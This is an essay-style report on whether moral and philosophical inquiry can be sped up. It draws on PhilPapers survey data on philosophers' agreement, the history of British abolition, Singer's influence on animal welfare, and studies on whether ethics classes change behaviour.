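For a realist, faster moral inquiry means that people reach true moral beliefs sooner. Parfit's view is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund moral inquiry, because a young subject with few researchers may have a lot of easy progress left to make. Huemer's account suggests that reformers can usually move a society only a short distance before others need time to get used to the new position, so more arguments wouldn't help much unless people could also accept them faster. And if evolution pushed our starting values in directions unrelated to the moral facts, as in the third step of Street's argument, faster reflection would only make our mistaken views more consistent sooner.

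On Kitcher's view, moral progress can speed up even if there are no independent moral facts, because people can solve problems earlier or later. It would help to look for ignored complaints before the people making them have to build a mass movement. This approach works less well for those who can't complain. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chickens can't go on strike, and that people may one day design digital minds that never object to servitude. Buchanan and Powell's theory suggests that preventing wars and epidemics may do more for moral progress than publishing more work in ethics, since frightened people tend to narrow their concern.

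If all moral claims are false, as error theorists think, there are no moral truths to discover faster, but inquiry could still help people drop their mistakes or agree on useful rules. Other anti-realist views allow some moral judgments to be correct. Street describes one on which a moral judgment is correct for someone if it would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting their judgments and principles until they fit together. A man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment may be mistaken by this standard, because the belief might not survive if he thought it through. If so, he could find this out this year or in thirty years, so it makes sense to talk about speeding up his inquiry.

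The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that if moral truth depends on what people would value under certain conditions, as an anti-realist might hold, AI systems should find it easier to discover, because claims about what people would value can be checked. But somebody has to choose the conditions, including how much weight people give their first intuitions, how much they care about having a simple theory, and how willing they are to end up far from where they began. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an anti-realist has no neutral way to make these choices.

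This matters less for one person who already knows how they want to reflect. For a whole society, anti-realists can speak of faster progress toward shared answers only where people's different ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusions. Where they don't, faster inquiry would show people sooner that they want incompatible things, which might be useful to know before they start bargaining.

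## How much philosophers agree, and how fast their views change

Optimists and pessimists about philosophy both make claims about how much philosophers agree, and for a long time they based those claims on little more than impressions. Two surveys that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, now provide better evidence. At the time of the first survey, they also asked philosophers to predict its results. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) reports that individual philosophers usually predicted badly, and that philosophers as a group substantially over- or underestimated the popularity of several important views.

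### The two surveys

In November 2009, Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments to take a survey, and 931 (47%) completed it. It had 30 questions, each with two to four short answers, such as "God: theism or atheism?" Respondents could accept an answer, lean toward it, or reject the choice, for example by saying the question was too unclear. Many of the labels are ambiguous, but Bourget and Chalmers kept them short because longer descriptions would have required more arbitrary decisions and introduced new ambiguities.

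Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* summarises the follow-up, which had 100 questions. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) took part. The group was much wider than the first survey's, and included faculty from smaller and less prestigious departments in six English-speaking countries, as well as philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least ten of the other 60.

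PhilPapers describes the 2020 survey as its most recent, so some of the answers may be out of date. For example, 3% of respondents thought some existing AI systems were conscious and 39% thought some future ones would be, but they answered before AI chatbots became part of everyday life.

### What philosophers believed in 2020

These results are ordered roughly from broad agreement to even splits. The percentages leave out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue well enough. Some rows add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose several answers.

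| Question | Answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Is abortion permissible in the first trimester? | Yes 82%, no 13% | 5% |
| Is there a world outside our minds? | Yes, and we know about it 80%; everything is mental 7%; we can't know 5% | 10% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18% | 7% |
| Is there a God? | No 67%, yes 19% | 14% |
| Are some moral claims true independently of what we think? | Yes (realism) 62%, no (anti-realism) 26% | 12% |
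| Do we have free will? | Yes, and determinism wouldn't rule it out 59%; yes, but determinism would rule it out 19%; no 11% | 11% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% | 16% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, only products such as milk 27%, neither 18% | 10% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes 39%, take one 31% | 30% |
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% | 18% |
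| Is time travel possible? | Yes 42%, no 41% | 17% |

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor lets someone take either a closed box or both the closed box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. People who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million. But the predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both gets the person $1,000 more, whatever the closed box contains.

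In ethics, philosophers agree more about some particular issues than about theory. The majority views on abortion and capital punishment each have the support of at least three-quarters, while consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics have almost equal support. (Deontologists start from duties that hold even when breaking them would have better results, and virtue ethicists start from good character.) This fits the idea that ethicists can agree about what to do without agreeing on why. But shared politics or lack of religion could also produce such agreement. Philosophers who believed in God were much less likely to think abortion permissible, and 53% of respondents preferred socialism, while 30% preferred capitalism.

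Majorities can make a profession sound more united than it is. In the survey, 52% of respondents said the mind is physical and 32% said it isn't. If we pick two respondents at random, the chance that both say it is physical is about 27%, and the chance that both say it isn't is about 10%, so they give the same one of these two answers only 37% of the time. Among those who took a side, the split is 62–38, and two of them agree 53% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone had tossed a coin. That gives a score of 0.06 on the simplified version of Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement that Chalmers suggests. On God, two respondents who took a side agree 66% of the time, for an alpha of 0.31, and on abortion they agree 76% of the time, for an alpha of 0.52.

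When asked whether there is any philosophical progress, 3.8% of respondents said none, 46.6% said a little and 41.7% said a lot. Few of them therefore share Dietrich's view that there has been none, and most of the rest are split almost evenly between a little and a lot. They were more confident about knowledge, with 56% saying there is a lot of philosophical knowledge. These are the opinions of people who have made philosophy their career, and the survey didn't define "a little" or "a lot".

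### What changed in eleven years

Belief in God among philosophers fell from 14.6% in 2009 to 12.5% in 2020, if we count only the 648 respondents in 2020 from 100 departments similar to the original 99, and count their answers in the old way. This is a fairer comparison than the headline figures, which rose from 15% to 19%. The 2020 group was much broader, and the added departments had more theists. Respondents could also endorse several answers more easily in 2020, and the headline figures for that year leave out people who skipped a question, while those for 2009 include them.

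The main measure of change is the swing, which shows how far an answer gained or lost ground against its rivals:

relative strength = an answer's share − the average share of the listed answers

swing = relative strength in 2020 − relative strength in 2009

In the matched departments, support for moral realism rose from 56.4% in 2009 to 59.9% in 2020, and support for anti-realism fell from 27.7% to 25.8%. Realism was 14.35 points above the two views' average share in 2009 (42.05%) and 17.05 points above it in 2020 (42.85%), so the swing toward realism was 2.7 points.

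The largest swing was 7.5 points against invariantism about knowledge claims. Invariantists think the standard for truly saying that someone "knows" something is always the same. Their main rivals, contextualists, think it depends on the speaker's situation, such as how much is at stake. The next largest swing was 6.7 points toward non-classical logic, which gives up some standard rule, such as that every statement is either true or false.

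Broken down by answer, both results look less like philosophers converting to the rival view. Invariantism lost 10.1 points, but contextualism gained only 2.3, and most of the difference went to "other". Classical logic lost 11.8 points, but non-classical logic gained only 1.6. Some philosophers may have decided that both sides were partly right, or found it easier to say so in 2020.

If philosophers were converging in general, most answers that led in 2009 should have gained ground. On 29 of the 30 shared questions (all but political philosophy), the leading answer gained on 13 and lost on 16. Four of the biggest questions had small gains that would, taken alone, suggest slow convergence: 3.5 points toward the view that free will is compatible with determinism, 2.7 toward moral realism, 1.8 toward atheism and 1.1 toward physicalism.

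This is only a rough test. A field could also converge by abandoning a popular mistake, in which case the leading view would lose support first. Many of the swings may also be noise. Even with random samples of this size, chance alone would typically move a swing by about two points either way. The safest reading is that the surveys found no general movement toward agreement, but covered too short a period to rule out a slow one.

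### Whether individuals changed their minds

Among philosophers who answered both surveys, most swings were under two points. The surveys' designers thought this tended to confirm the common impression that philosophers don't often change their views. They may be right, but a swing measures only net change. If ten philosophers in a hundred gave up physicalism and ten others adopted it, the swing would be zero, even though a fifth of them had changed their minds.

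The biggest swing among these people was 5.9 points against diverting the trolley in the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Unlike the 2009 survey, the 2020 survey also asked about the footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The order of the two questions made a large difference. Among philosophers who took a side and wouldn't push the man, 84% would divert the trolley if they saw that question first, but only 67% would if they saw the footbridge question first. So the largest apparent change of mind may come mostly from the added question.

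That difference of more than 16 points is also bigger than any change in eleven years. It's worrying for anyone who treats philosophers' moral judgments as data. But it seems unusual, because the designers found no clear effect of order in nine other pairs of related questions.

In some cases, overall opinion in departments shifted while individuals' views stayed the same or shifted the other way. The matched departments moved 4.3 points toward accepting a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience), while people who answered twice moved 1.5 points against it. New philosophers must account for much of the difference. Where views change mainly through hiring and retirement, better arguments can change the profession's overall opinion only as fast as new people enter it.

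Age differences may hint at where opinion is going. In the 2020 survey, veganism had one of the strongest links with age of any answer, and younger philosophers were more likely to favour it. If they keep that view, support will grow as older philosophers retire. But people may become less strict as they get older, and there is no earlier figure to compare with because the question was new.

### How long agreement would take

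Suppose philosophers split 55–45 on a two-option question. To reach 90–10, the leading answer needs a swing of 35 points. At the fastest pace in the matched departments, 7.5 points in eleven years, that would take:

35 ÷ 7.5 × 11 ≈ 51 years

It would take about 190 years at a rate of two points every eleven years. An estimate for a similar case, based on Chalmers's guess about the last two centuries, was 400 to 800 years.

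None of these figures is a forecast. The 51-year figure is based on the most extreme result from dozens of answers, which chance probably exaggerated. It also depends on opinion moving in the same direction for half a century, and on philosophers who leave one side joining the other, which is mostly not what happened with invariantism. But a new argument or discovery could change opinion much faster than anything did between 2009 and 2020. The calculation does show that, at recent rates, even an unusually fast-moving dispute would take longer than most philosophers' careers to settle.

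Settling one dispute probably wouldn't settle many others, so anyone hoping to speed up convergence can't expect to do it with one breakthrough. Philosophers don't divide into a few large camps that agree on everything. In the survey, belief in God was one of the best predictors of philosophers' other answers. Believers were much more likely to reject physicalism, for example, but belief in God explained only 3.5% of the variation in the other answers.

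### How far to trust the figures

The questions were likely to produce disagreement because the designers wanted topics that philosophers discuss widely and that fit a multiple-choice format. They didn't ask whether matter is just extension, or whether Lewis's proof about conditionals is valid, because nearly everyone would have given the same answer. The surveys therefore can't be used to count the problems that Stoljar says philosophers have solved. They also can't be used to make the comparison with science that Chalmers's argument needs, because they covered only philosophers.

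This objection has less force against the figures on change. The designers chose the 30 shared questions in 2009, so philosophers had eleven years to move toward agreement on them. Checking whether they did is close to Chalmers's own test, although he had centuries in mind.

The short answers may also misrepresent what people think. In 2009, 39% of specialists rejected the choice between empiricism and rationalism, the views that knowledge comes mainly from experience or mainly from reason. A large "other" group can hide agreement on some third view. The answers can also hide disagreement, since two people who both choose "physicalism" may mean different things by it.

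The respondents weren't a random sample. Of the 1,785 in 2020, 1,430 identified with the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments, and only 113 with the continental tradition, which grew out of French and German philosophy. The survey's designers left out questions from non-Western and non-analytic traditions because they couldn't find any that fit the format and were familiar to enough respondents. So we can't infer much from the results about philosophers who work in other languages and traditions.

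The designers tried to correct for some of the bias by giving more weight to groups with lower response rates. Most results changed by less than three points. One of the largest changes was a fall from 54% to 45% in the share who said that true contradictions are impossible. But the designers could correct only for gender and area of specialisation. People who think philosophy is too subtle for multiple-choice questions probably didn't complete a survey with fifty of them, and nobody knows what they would have said.

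### Whether specialists agree more

If careful study leads people to the truth, specialists should agree more than other philosophers do. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers found that the two groups' answers differed by about nine percentage points on average. The 2020 results show that specialists are sometimes more united and sometimes less. These figures leave out "other" answers:

| Specialists | Answer | Specialists | Other philosophers | Are specialists more united? |
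|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theorists | Take only one box in Newcomb's problem | 23% | 46% | Yes |
| Philosophers of art | Aesthetic value is objective | 75% | 53% | Yes |
| Philosophers of mind | The mind is physical | 67% | 61% | Slightly |
| Philosophers of religion | God exists | 78% | 17% | No, and most hold the opposite view |
| Philosophers of science | Scientific realism | 77% | 84% | No |
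| Logicians | Classical logic | 54% | 73% | No |

(Scientific realists think that science aims at, and often reaches, the truth about things nobody can observe, such as electrons.)

Philosophy of religion is the clearest case of likely self-selection. Someone who believes in God has an obvious reason to study the subject, and an atheist may prefer to work on something else. Some people may become believers by studying the arguments, but that probably doesn't explain most of the 61-point gap.

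In decision theory, specialists' views are more likely to reflect expertise. A preference for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem seems unlikely to draw anyone into the field, so the specialists probably learned something there that changed their minds or made them surer of what they already thought. But they may have learned a good argument or just absorbed their teachers' prevailing opinion. The sample was also small, with fewer than fifty decision theorists giving an opinion on the problem.

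To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey students before they specialise and again years later, and compare those who went into a field with those who didn't. Without such a study, the figures can show only that specialists have distinctive opinions. Bourget and Chalmers make the same point about their 2009 results, and leave open whether specialists are more likely to be right.

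Logicians may be less united because they know more about the alternatives. Most philosophers learn classical logic as students and have little reason to question it, whereas logicians spend their time on the cases where it seems to fail. Epistemologists are also less united than other philosophers about knowledge claims. Among those who chose a listed answer, 50% of epistemologists favoured contextualism, compared with 71% of other philosophers. So the shift toward contextualism since 2009 isn't obviously a case of philosophers adopting the experts' view.

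Even where specialists agree, other philosophers may not adopt their view. According to LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), Lewis Ross thinks that philosophy now divides its labour finely, much as a mature science does, but that philosophers are notoriously sceptical about deferring to one another. A chemist can use another laboratory's result without repeating the experiment. But if philosophers insist on judging every argument for themselves, they have to work through a specialist's reasoning before accepting the conclusion, and few have time to do that outside their own field.

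## What drove moral change in history

Faster moral inquiry would bring more moral progress only if inquiry helps cause that progress. People changed their minds about slavery, but the cause may have been arguments, a war, or slavery becoming unprofitable. Historians have studied this question especially closely for Britain, which abolished its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in its colonies in 1833.

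### How Britain abolished slavery

In 1688 Quakers in Pennsylvania wrote a protest against slavery. The historian Alec Ryrie, in *How We Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (2015), calls it the world's first unreserved denunciation of slavery, although Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, arguably made one earlier. The Pennsylvania protest had little effect even on other Quakers, who went on owning and trading slaves for another seventy years. The public campaign in Britain began almost a century after the protest.

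| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1758–61 | Quakers resolve to stop owning and trading slaves |
| 1772 | An English court rules that slaveholders can't ship slaves out of the country |
| 1783 | Britain concedes American independence, and campaigners send Parliament the first petition against the slave trade |
| 1787 | Activists in London found a society to abolish the trade |
| 1792 | The House of Commons votes for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords blocks it |
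| 1807 | Parliament abolishes the slave trade |
| 1823 | Campaigners found a society for the gradual abolition of slavery itself |
| 1831–32 | About 60,000 slaves go on strike in Jamaica |
| 1833 | Parliament abolishes slavery in the colonies and compensates the owners |

In 1791 the Commons refused by 163 to 88 to let William Wilberforce, the campaign's leader in Parliament, introduce a bill to abolish the slave trade, according to the University of Innsbruck's *English Literature and Slavery 1772-1834*. In 1807 it backed abolition by 283 to 16, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*. The main moral arguments hardly changed in those sixteen years, but the government did. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the ministers who took office in 1806 included several long-standing opponents of the trade, who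 had come to power for unrelated reasons. The Reform Act of 1832, also passed for reasons unconnected with slavery, gave more people the vote, and the Parliament they elected was much more open to emancipation.

These dates suggest that argument didn't decide when Parliament acted. But campaigners had kept the issue alive through fifteen bad years, so abolition was one of the few things the new ministers could agree to do.

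### Whether slavery stopped paying

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished slavery for economic reasons. He thought the Caribbean colonies had gone into irreversible decline after American independence, and that slavery no longer suited an economy moving toward free trade.

Historians began to undermine this account in the 1970s. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Roger Anstey, Seymour Drescher and David Eltis showed that the British slave system was still expanding at the start of the nineteenth century. Slave labour in the Americas was most important economically after Britain had left the slave trade. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. British owners gave it up only when Parliament forced them to and compensated them.

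Economic interests still mattered. Few people in Britain owned slaves, so someone in Nottingham could sign a petition against slavery with almost nothing to lose. In the United States, where slaveholders had far more power, slavery ended only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Economics therefore helps explain why the British were easier to persuade than the Americans, but not why anyone set out to persuade them. Brown also thinks historians have more to learn about how abolition was connected to the Industrial Revolution, which was under way in Britain at the same time.

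### Religion and the American war

Ryrie calls abolitionism a religious movement first and last. British Protestants believed that God punished nations for their sins, and in 1783, after losing the American colonies, they were looking for the sin that had brought this punishment. That year, a court heard an insurance claim over the slave ship *Zong*, whose crew had deliberately drowned 131 captives. Campaigners publicised the case, and many people who had hardly thought about the slave trade learned what it involved.

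But religious belief alone can't explain the change. The Dutch were Protestants too, but they had almost no abolitionist movement and kept slavery until 1863. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious while he worked as a slave-ship captain. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to view that work with horror only after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade.

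Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that most Britons who thought about slavery already disliked it but saw no reason to do anything until the American Revolution gave them one. Each side used slavery to embarrass the other. The British pointed out that colonists who demanded liberty owned slaves, and the colonists replied that British merchants sold the slaves. After the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show that a person, a church or the whole empire was virtuous. Evangelicals hoped it would make piety fashionable. Thomas Clarkson, the movement's main organiser, was in his early twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think such motives made them insincere.

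On this account, argument plays a smaller but still important part. Accusing an opponent of owning slaves works only if people already think there is something shameful about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a later interview, Brown says he now gives more weight to new moral ideas than he did in the book. Inquiry clearly removed at least one excuse for slavery, the old defence that slaves were prisoners of war whose captors had spared their lives. Critics in the eighteenth century made this defence look ridiculous.

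Inquiry also contributed to the campaign more directly. In 1785, Cambridge University set a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. Clarkson took up the subject for the competition, won, and then decided that if his essay was right, someone ought to act. Academic ethics rarely has practical effects this quickly, and the competition did so partly because it came just after the American war.

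### Honour and old arguments

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah claims that people knew the moral arguments against duelling, footbinding and slavery long before they changed their behaviour. In his view, they changed less because of these arguments than because their idea of what was honourable changed.

Footbinding is a good example. Chinese families had crushed their daughters' feet for nearly a thousand years, and earlier attempts to ban the practice had failed. In 1898 the official Kang Youwei warned the emperor that footbinding made foreigners ridicule China more than anything else did. In one conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate of footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero by 1919.

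Appiah thinks honour helped British abolitionists in three ways. People wanted Britain to look better than America, industrial cities competed to send Parliament the earliest or largest petitions, and workers came to feel that slavery degraded all manual labour. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* reports that one petition from Manchester had 10,639 signatures, equal to more than a fifth of the town's population. In the final months before emancipation, 1.5 million people signed petitions.

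The New York Review of Books objects that the arguments against slavery were new to large numbers of people in the late eighteenth century. Aristotle and Aquinas had accepted slavery, and John Locke had defended it in the Americas. The Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, quotes the historian Robert Fogel's remark that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years". Brown, by contrast, says that nearly every moral tradition has called slavery unnatural.

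Both can be roughly right. People had long thought of slavery as a misfortune, and sometimes objected to enslaving a particular group. In the sixteenth century, for example, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave Native Americans. But hardly anyone had argued that slavery was wrong everywhere and that governments should end it. Most people first heard that argument only a few decades before Parliament acted on it. If it was the argument that mattered, Appiah gives it too little credit. His claim is more convincing about duelling, which British gentlemen kept up for centuries although the law and the church condemned it.

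### Pressure from the people affected

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that argument usually fails when the people who need persuading benefit from the injustice. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) gives Condorcet as an example. He thought slavery violated people's rights, but proposed freeing most slaves only after decades, to protect the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes. When he argued for women's rights, he wanted them recognised at once. Anderson concludes that he was biased, and that thinking harder on his own didn't correct the bias.

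Anderson thinks bias is easier to correct when those who suffer under a rule refuse to go along with it. Slaveholders in the American South wrote at length that their slaves were happier than northern factory workers. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and northern workers didn't go south and ask to be slaves. Anderson calls such resistance "contention", a term that also covers strikes, boycotts and mass petitions. She regards it as part of moral inquiry, because she thinks moral rules have to be ones that everybody could accept, and mass refusal is evidence that a rule fails this test. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) applies the same idea to what happens after a reform, treating emancipation as an experiment in which freed people showed what freedom required by contesting the terms of their work.

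In Britain, resistance by slaves clearly mattered, but it didn't correct people's biases as neatly as her theory suggests. The Jamaican strike of 1831–32 was mostly peaceful, and the authorities hanged its leader, Samuel Sharpe. The strike helped bring about emancipation the next year, but according to Ryrie, what outraged the British public was how Jamaican whites had treated white missionaries. In 1823, the death of one missionary in a Demerara prison had caused far more outcry in Britain than the killing of 250 slaves. And in the 1790s, stories of violence from the slave uprising in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had made abolition look naive and helped delay it.

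Contention also can't be the only way to correct moral bias, since many countries have laws to protect animals and young children, who can't protest. And people sometimes organise to defend an injustice, so someone still has to work out which complaints are justified. Anderson's account is most useful as advice about whom to listen to. If she's right, helping excluded people make themselves heard could speed up moral inquiry more than hiring ethicists would.

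### Whether abolition had to happen

If slavery was bound to end anyway, the abolitionists' arguments could at most have ended it sooner. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it wasn't bound to end. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, explains that MacAskill relies heavily on Brown but stresses the choices of activists, writers, politicians and rebels, where Brown stresses the unusual political situation after the American war.

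Brown thinks the start of the antislavery movement was the unlikely step, because nobody had organised anything like it before. Once it existed and each generation renewed it, a ban became much more likely. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without the movement.

Many readers of MacAskill's book found this hard to believe, and 80,000 Hours put their objections to Brown. Some argued that people in richer and better-educated countries tend to value individual freedom more. Brown replied that the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and that Rome was also rich and kept slaves. Another objection was that slave labour would have been useless in a modern economy. Brown pointed out that slaves had worked as bureaucrats, soldiers and household servants, and that owners had also exploited them for sex, so slavery could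 have survived the decline of plantations. He was more sympathetic to the argument that wider voting rights would have weakened slaveholders, at least in Western Europe.

Brown's replies show that wealth doesn't guarantee abolition, but they don't show that abolition was a fluke. Whether it was a fluke is hard to tell, because later abolitions weren't independent of the first. Britain used its navy and diplomats to make other countries give up the slave trade, and Brown says no country abolished slavery without British example or force. That is a little too strong, since the slaves of Saint-Domingue freed themselves in the 1790s. Their revolution suggests that slavery could have ended in some places without British influence.

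Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition was "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that it wasn't inevitable. There is good evidence that the timing of abolition depended on accidents, and Parliament could easily have acted decades later than it did. The evidence that slavery might otherwise still be legal today is much weaker, and that claim conflicts with Huemer's view that people were likely to recognise the injustice eventually.

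### Bentham and Singer

Most of the people in this story were not philosophers, so the cases of Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer test more directly what philosophical arguments can do.

Around 1785, Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law shouldn't punish sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. He reasoned that it gave pleasure to those involved and harmed nobody. He never published the essay, probably because he feared what people would say about him, and it first appeared in full in 1978. Parliament had legalised sex in private between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, about 180 years after he wrote it. The essay can't have had much to do with that change, because hardly anyone had read it.

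Philosophy also had some effect through John Stuart Mill, who grew up under Bentham's influence. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended legalising private, consensual sex between men on similar grounds. When the judge Patrick Devlin attacked the committee's reasoning, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew on Mill to defend it. Parliament changed the law in 1967. But France had stopped treating sex between men as a crime in 1791, before Mill was born, so reform didn't depend on his argument.

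Singer's influence is easier to trace. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argued that if a being can suffer, its species is no reason to ignore its suffering. Henry Spira, a teacher and former union activist, had attended a course Singer taught in New York. In 1976 Spira began a campaign against experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History, and the museum ended the experiments the following year.

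Farming has changed much more slowly. The European Union's ban on the barest kind of battery cage for hens took full effect in 2012, 37 years after Singer's book. Singer deserves only part of the credit, since Ruth Harrison, who wasn't a philosopher, had exposed conditions on factory farms in 1964. The basic argument was also much older. Bentham wrote in 1789 that the important question about animals is whether they can suffer.

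### Experiments on argument and conduct

Historians can't test what would have happened in the 1780s without the pamphlets, but researchers can test whether arguments change smaller choices. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read an article, had the option of watching a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers then checked 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, which covered 495 of the students before and after the class.

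Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, a drop of roughly one meat purchase in seven. In the other group it stayed at 52%. Opinions differed by more, with 43% of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The study couldn't show whether the article, the video or the discussion made the difference, or what students ate off campus.

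The same researchers later ran a similar study in which all the students read the article and half watched footage from factory farms. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, though the researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students and hadn't chosen the comparison group at random. The footage made no detectable difference to students' opinions. This suggests that reading and discussing an argument can change some people's minds without shocking pictures.

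Arguments can also increase donations, but not reliably. Schwitzgebel and Christopher McVey tried to write a philosophical argument that would make people give more, and failed. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for one. Readers had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could promise some of it to charity. Those who read a passage from a physics textbook gave $2.58 on average, while those who read the winning entry, by Singer and Matthew Lindauer, gave $3.98. Singer and Lindauer pointed out that $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind, and that many parents would pay $25,000 to save their own child's sight. They argued that readers should therefore give, unless the other child matters less than a thousandth as much. The result is encouraging, but this was the best of many entries, and giving away money you haven't yet won is easier than giving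 away savings.

If argument strongly improved behaviour, people who study ethics for a living should behave especially well. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields about eight issues, including voting, charity and keeping in touch with their mothers. On none of them did ethicists behave clearly better than both other groups. Their answers about meat were the most striking:

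| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think it is bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate some at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

Schönegger and Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found much the same overall, except that ethicists there did report eating less meat. Neither study shows what the ethicists would have been like if they had chosen another subject. Perhaps they started out worse than other professors and studying ethics improved them a little, but it is hard to believe that it improved them a lot.

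These results fit the gap Brown describes between disliking slavery and doing something about it. A good argument can change what people think and, to a smaller extent, what they do. Changing a law may be easier than changing habits, because voters can support a ban without first giving anything up.

### Where the delay lies

| Change | Early argument for it | When it happened | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
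| Britain abolishes its slave trade | Quaker petition, 1688 | 1807 | 119 years |
| Britain abolishes colonial slavery | Quaker petition, 1688 | 1833 | 145 years |
| England and Wales legalise sex between men | Bentham's unpublished essay, about 1785 | 1967 | 182 years |
| The EU bans barren battery cages | Singer's *Animal Liberation*, 1975 | 2012 | 37 years |

The lags depend heavily on where one starts counting. Abolition of the slave trade came only 20 years after the founding of the London society, while the ban on battery cages came 223 years after Bentham's remark about suffering. But in every case, people took decades or longer to accept an argument that somebody had already made.

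Nobody can reliably quantify how much argument contributed to moral change. It probably had a large influence on what reformers demanded, since nobody learned that slavery was wrong from the American war or the rivalry between industrial cities. When reformers succeeded depended much less on argument than on wars, elections and how much the people who had to agree to the change stood to lose.

Finding arguments sooner would therefore have made less difference than getting people to accept them sooner. If the Pennsylvania Quakers had written their 1688 petition ten years earlier, Parliament would almost certainly not have abolished the slave trade in 1797 instead of 1807. But if Clarkson and his allies hadn't had a case ready after the American war, Britain might have missed its best opportunity in decades. Faster inquiry is most likely to help when an opportunity is close and nobody has yet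 worked out what to ask for.

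## Whether new methods have sped philosophy up

Chalmers thinks philosophers may need new methods to settle their big questions. They have been adopting new methods since at least 1879, when the German mathematician Gottlob Frege published a logical notation for words like "every" and "some".

### Logic and formal semantics

For two thousand years before Frege, most logicians used Aristotle's system, which can handle "all horses are animals" but not sentences that combine several words like "all" and "some". "Everyone loves someone" can mean that each person loves somebody, or that there is one person everybody loves. In Frege's system the two meanings have different formulas, and anyone can check what follows from each.

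In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that can be stated by definite rules leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. This seriously weakened the case for formalism, roughly the view that mathematics is just the manipulation of symbols according to rules. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers says that formal and scientific results rarely produce agreement on big questions. He counts Gödel's result as one of a few partial exceptions, along with the effect of evolution on belief in God and of relativity on presentism, the view that only the present exists. (According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which events are happening now.) In all three cases, modified versions of the old view still have serious defenders.

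Most research in logic now belongs to mathematics and computer science. Philosophers still disagree about which logic is correct. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 54% favoured classical logic and 26% a non-classical one.

Formal semantics has a similar history. Around 1970 the logician Richard Montague applied the tools of logic to English. He treated "no dog barked" as true if the set of dogs and the set of things that barked have no members in common. So "no dog barked" implies "no dog barked loudly", but "some dog barked" doesn't imply "some dog barked loudly", since the dog may have barked quietly. In the late 1970s the linguist William Ladusaw used this difference to explain why English speakers can say "no dog ever barked" but not "some dog ever barked". Words like "ever" need a context in which the broader claim implies the narrower one. Linguists have since refined this rule, but it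 was a discovery about a question that earlier philosophers of language had no way to investigate. Philosophers still haven't settled what makes words mean anything at all.

### What happens when questions leave philosophy

In both cases a new discipline split off from philosophy, a process called disciplinary speciation, and philosophers kept the questions that the new methods couldn't settle. This makes philosophy look slower than it is, because people stop counting a question as philosophical once there is a reliable way to answer it. Chalmers thinks this partly explains why philosophy looks slow, but he sees two limits to the explanation.

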